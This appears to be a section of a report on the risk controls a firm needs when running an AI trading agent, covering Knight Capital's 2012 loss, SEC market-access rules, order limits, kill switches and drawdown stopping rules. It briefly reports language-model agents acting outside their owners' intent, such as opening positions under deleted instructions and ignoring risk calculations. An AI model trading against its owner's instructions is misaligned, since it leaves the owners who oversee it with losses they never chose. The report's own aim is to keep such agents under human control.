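People in the business disagree about how soon this will change. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 20 November 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the danger of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships. In crypto, the head of the analytics company Nansen expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). Both sides have an interest in their own forecast. They may also be predicting different things, since an agent that carries out a person's instructions is much easier to build than one that decides what to buy.

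Public contests may also miss the agents that work. ThinkAdvisor reports that Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knows of no trading bot with a lasting edge but expects anyone who builds one to keep quiet about it. That seems right, so the public record probably understates what the best private systems can do.

### Learned agents that banks already use

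The best evidence against general pessimism about learned agents comes from execution, which means carrying out an order that somebody else has chosen. The Financial Times reported in 2017 that JPMorgan was using a system called LOXM, which had learned from real and simulated trades, to execute share orders in Europe. *Idiosyncrasies and Challenges of Data Driven Learning in Electronic Trading* (2018), by researchers at the bank, describes a second generation of its reinforcement-learning engine for placing orders. The engine was running live, and its policy was restricted to a limited range of actions. In 2020 the Canadian bank RBC launched Aiden, which uses deep reinforcement learning to trade close to the day's volume-weighted average price.

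The banks have reason to praise their own products, and neither seems to have published a controlled comparison with its older programs, so it is hard to know how much the learning adds. But they did use learned policies in real markets, which shows that moving an agent out of a simulator can work for some tasks.

Execution is a much easier task than the firm's. The client has already decided what to buy and how much, so a bad policy can waste some money on the price but can't build up an unlimited position. Feedback also arrives fast, because a large bank could quickly send 10,000 orders through the new program and 10,000 through the old one. If the cost of each order, measured against the day's average price, has a standard deviation of 0.3%, the bank can then measure the difference in average cost with a standard error of 0.004%.

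The firm could use this by letting a tested execution program place the orders and limiting the new agent to choosing shares. Fewer new things could then go wrong at the same time.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A trading system can also ruin a firm without having learned anything wrong. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, whose order router followed rules that people had written.

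Knight wrote code to take part in a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and it never retested Power Peg afterwards.

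In late July, Knight installed the new code in stages, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had been filled.

While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The firm ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. Investors rescued the company with $400 million a few days later, and a rival took it over the following year.

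Several checks could have limited the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse because the old function started on those servers too.

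Knight had used a staged rollout, but the stages didn't help because nobody checked each one. None of this is evidence about learned policies, but it matters to the firm because its agent also runs inside ordinary software, which somebody will update. Barton and colleagues found a fault similar to Knight's in one of their language-model agents, which opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy instructions that its owner had deleted.

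Knight Capital tried to repair its software while it was still trading, which wasted time and spread the fault. Operators should therefore block a runaway program's orders first and look for the cause afterwards.

### The market-access rule and the firm's own limits

The SEC had adopted its market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a credit or capital limit, if its price or size appears to be a mistake, or if it seems to duplicate earlier orders. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

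The rule mainly protects the broker and the market. The firm's broker might reasonably set a credit limit far above what the firm can afford to lose, and it has no duty to ask whether the agent's strategy makes sense. The firm should ask the broker for tighter limits and run a second set itself, on a computer that the agent can't change. At full size, these would be sensible starting values:

| Limit | Normal level | Setting | Response |
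|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one order | Up to $1 million, if a holding becomes a short position | $1.2 million | Reject the order |
| Price | Close to the last trade | 3% away | Reject the order |
| Total trades in a day | $20 million | $40 million | Block all further orders |
| Total positions | $50 million | $55 million | Allow only orders that reduce them |
| Loss in a day | $315,000 up or down | $1 million | Open no new positions until a person has reviewed the loss |

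With the daily cap, a fault like Knight's could cause at most 40 million dollars of trades. If each trade wasted 0.1% of its value, the firm would lose 40,000 dollars, plus any loss on the unwanted positions before it closed them. If returns followed a bell curve, an agent that was working properly would reach the daily loss limit about once in five years. Real returns have more extreme days, so the firm should expect the agent to reach the limit more often.

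Limits written into an agent's instructions are weaker than limits that block orders. In Wang's tests, asking a model to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets reliably reduced its shareholdings. But when Barton and colleagues required agents to work out how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position, the agents that did so chose the same position sizes as before. Automatic orders that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 0.39% per position, mostly by avoiding complete losses, but the agents still lost money overall.

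Automatic exits can fail too. In one 48-hour period, a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without protective orders. The firm should therefore reject any new position whose protective orders aren't already in place.

A kill switch needs three separate controls: one to block new orders, one to cancel orders still waiting at the exchange, and one to close positions. A single button for all three would force the firm to close its positions even when the only problem is a broken price feed. A named person and a deputy should be able to use the first two controls at any time without permission, because a mistaken block of an hour costs very little. The firm should test all three during the 500,000-dollar stage, and someone other than those two people should decide when trading restarts.

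### A stopping rule for the agent

The order limits catch sudden faults. The firm also needs a rule for slow losses, as a backstop to the CUSUM alarm. The simplest is a limit on the drawdown. If the agent's true Sharpe ratio is s and the limit is x times the portfolio's yearly volatility, the average time until the agent reaches the limit is

(e^(2sx) − 1 − 2sx) / (2s²)

years, or x² if s is zero. This assumes constant volatility and no sudden jumps. At full size, the firm's yearly volatility is 5 million dollars, which gives these averages:

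| Drawdown limit | Healthy agent, ratio of 0.9 | Worthless agent, ratio of 0 | Harmful agent, ratio of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2.0 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| $7.5 million | 6.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.0 year |
| $10 million | 19.8 years | 4.0 years | 1.5 years |
| $15 million | 133 years | 9.0 years | 2.5 years |

Stopping too late is expensive if the agent has become harmful. An agent with a ratio of −1 loses $5 million a year on average, so a limit of $10 million instead of $5 million costs the firm about $4.7 million more before the agent stops.

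Stopping too early is also expensive. Suppose each stop leads to a three-month review, after which a healthy agent resumes trading. The firm gives up about 1.1 million dollars of expected profit and pays 0.1 million to close and reopen its positions. With the 5 million limit, a healthy agent is stopped about every two years, at an average cost of 0.5 million a year, compared with about 0.06 million a year with the 10 million limit.

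The tighter limit is therefore worthwhile if the agent has more than about a 10% chance each year of turning harmful, which seems quite plausible for a new agent, given how many of its assumptions could fail. But this assumes the review gets the right answer. If the firm instead scrapped the agent at the first stop and lost three more years of profit, a false alarm would cost over 13 million dollars, and the tighter limit would be a bad idea.

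The firm could reasonably use both limits. At a drawdown of 5 million dollars, or 10% of its full positions, it would halve its positions and start a review of costs, fills, data and software. At 10 million dollars, or 20%, it would stop the agent, and only the independent reviewer could approve a restart. The same percentages would apply in the earlier stages, so the small trial would stop after losing about 100,000 dollars from its peak.

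The firm should write these numbers down before the trial starts, because after a large loss the people who built the agent will find reasons to wait, and others may want to sell everything at once.

### Closing positions in a falling market

A rule to sell after losses can trigger sales near the market's low. Wang's agents sold near the low in the backtest of 2020, though no rule forced them to. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to only 42%. They traded this way even though the models' training data may have covered that year.

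The firm's portfolio is half long and half short, so a fall in the whole market would hurt it less than a rush by similar funds to close the same trades, as happened over three days in August 2007. At the firm's size and leverage, those days would have cost it 1.7 million dollars, and the rebound on the fourth day would have earned back 1.5 million. If the firm had decided after the third day to stop the agent, it could have closed everything before trading began on the fourth, closed a fifth of its positions each morning, or ignored its decision and kept everything.

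The table assumes that closing the whole portfolio in a panic costs 0.5% of its value, or 250,000 dollars. In the first case, prices rebound the next day as they did in 2007 and then stay flat. In the second, the portfolio goes on losing at the third day's rate for five more days. Results are in millions of dollars:

| Response | Prices rebound | Losses continue |
|---|---|---|
| Close everything at once | −0.25 | −0.25 |
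| Close a fifth each day | +0.9 | −1.7 |
| Keep everything | +1.5 | −3.6 |

On these figures, closing every position at once has the best average result only if the chance of further losses is above about 45%. Keeping every position is best below about 22%, and closing gradually is best in between. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely during a panic, which is a good reason to make the gradual exit the default. It also suits this agent, because it normally holds each position for only about five days.

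There are two exceptions. If the firm took the positions by mistake, as Knight did, it has no reason to expect a gain from them and should close them as soon as it can get a tolerable price. If the firm has borrowed heavily, its lenders may not allow it five days.

The firm should reduce its long and short positions together, however fast it closes them. If it sold all 25 million dollars of its long positions first, it would be left with 25 million dollars of unhedged short positions. A 5% rise in the market, which is common during a crash, would then cost it another 1.25 million dollars.
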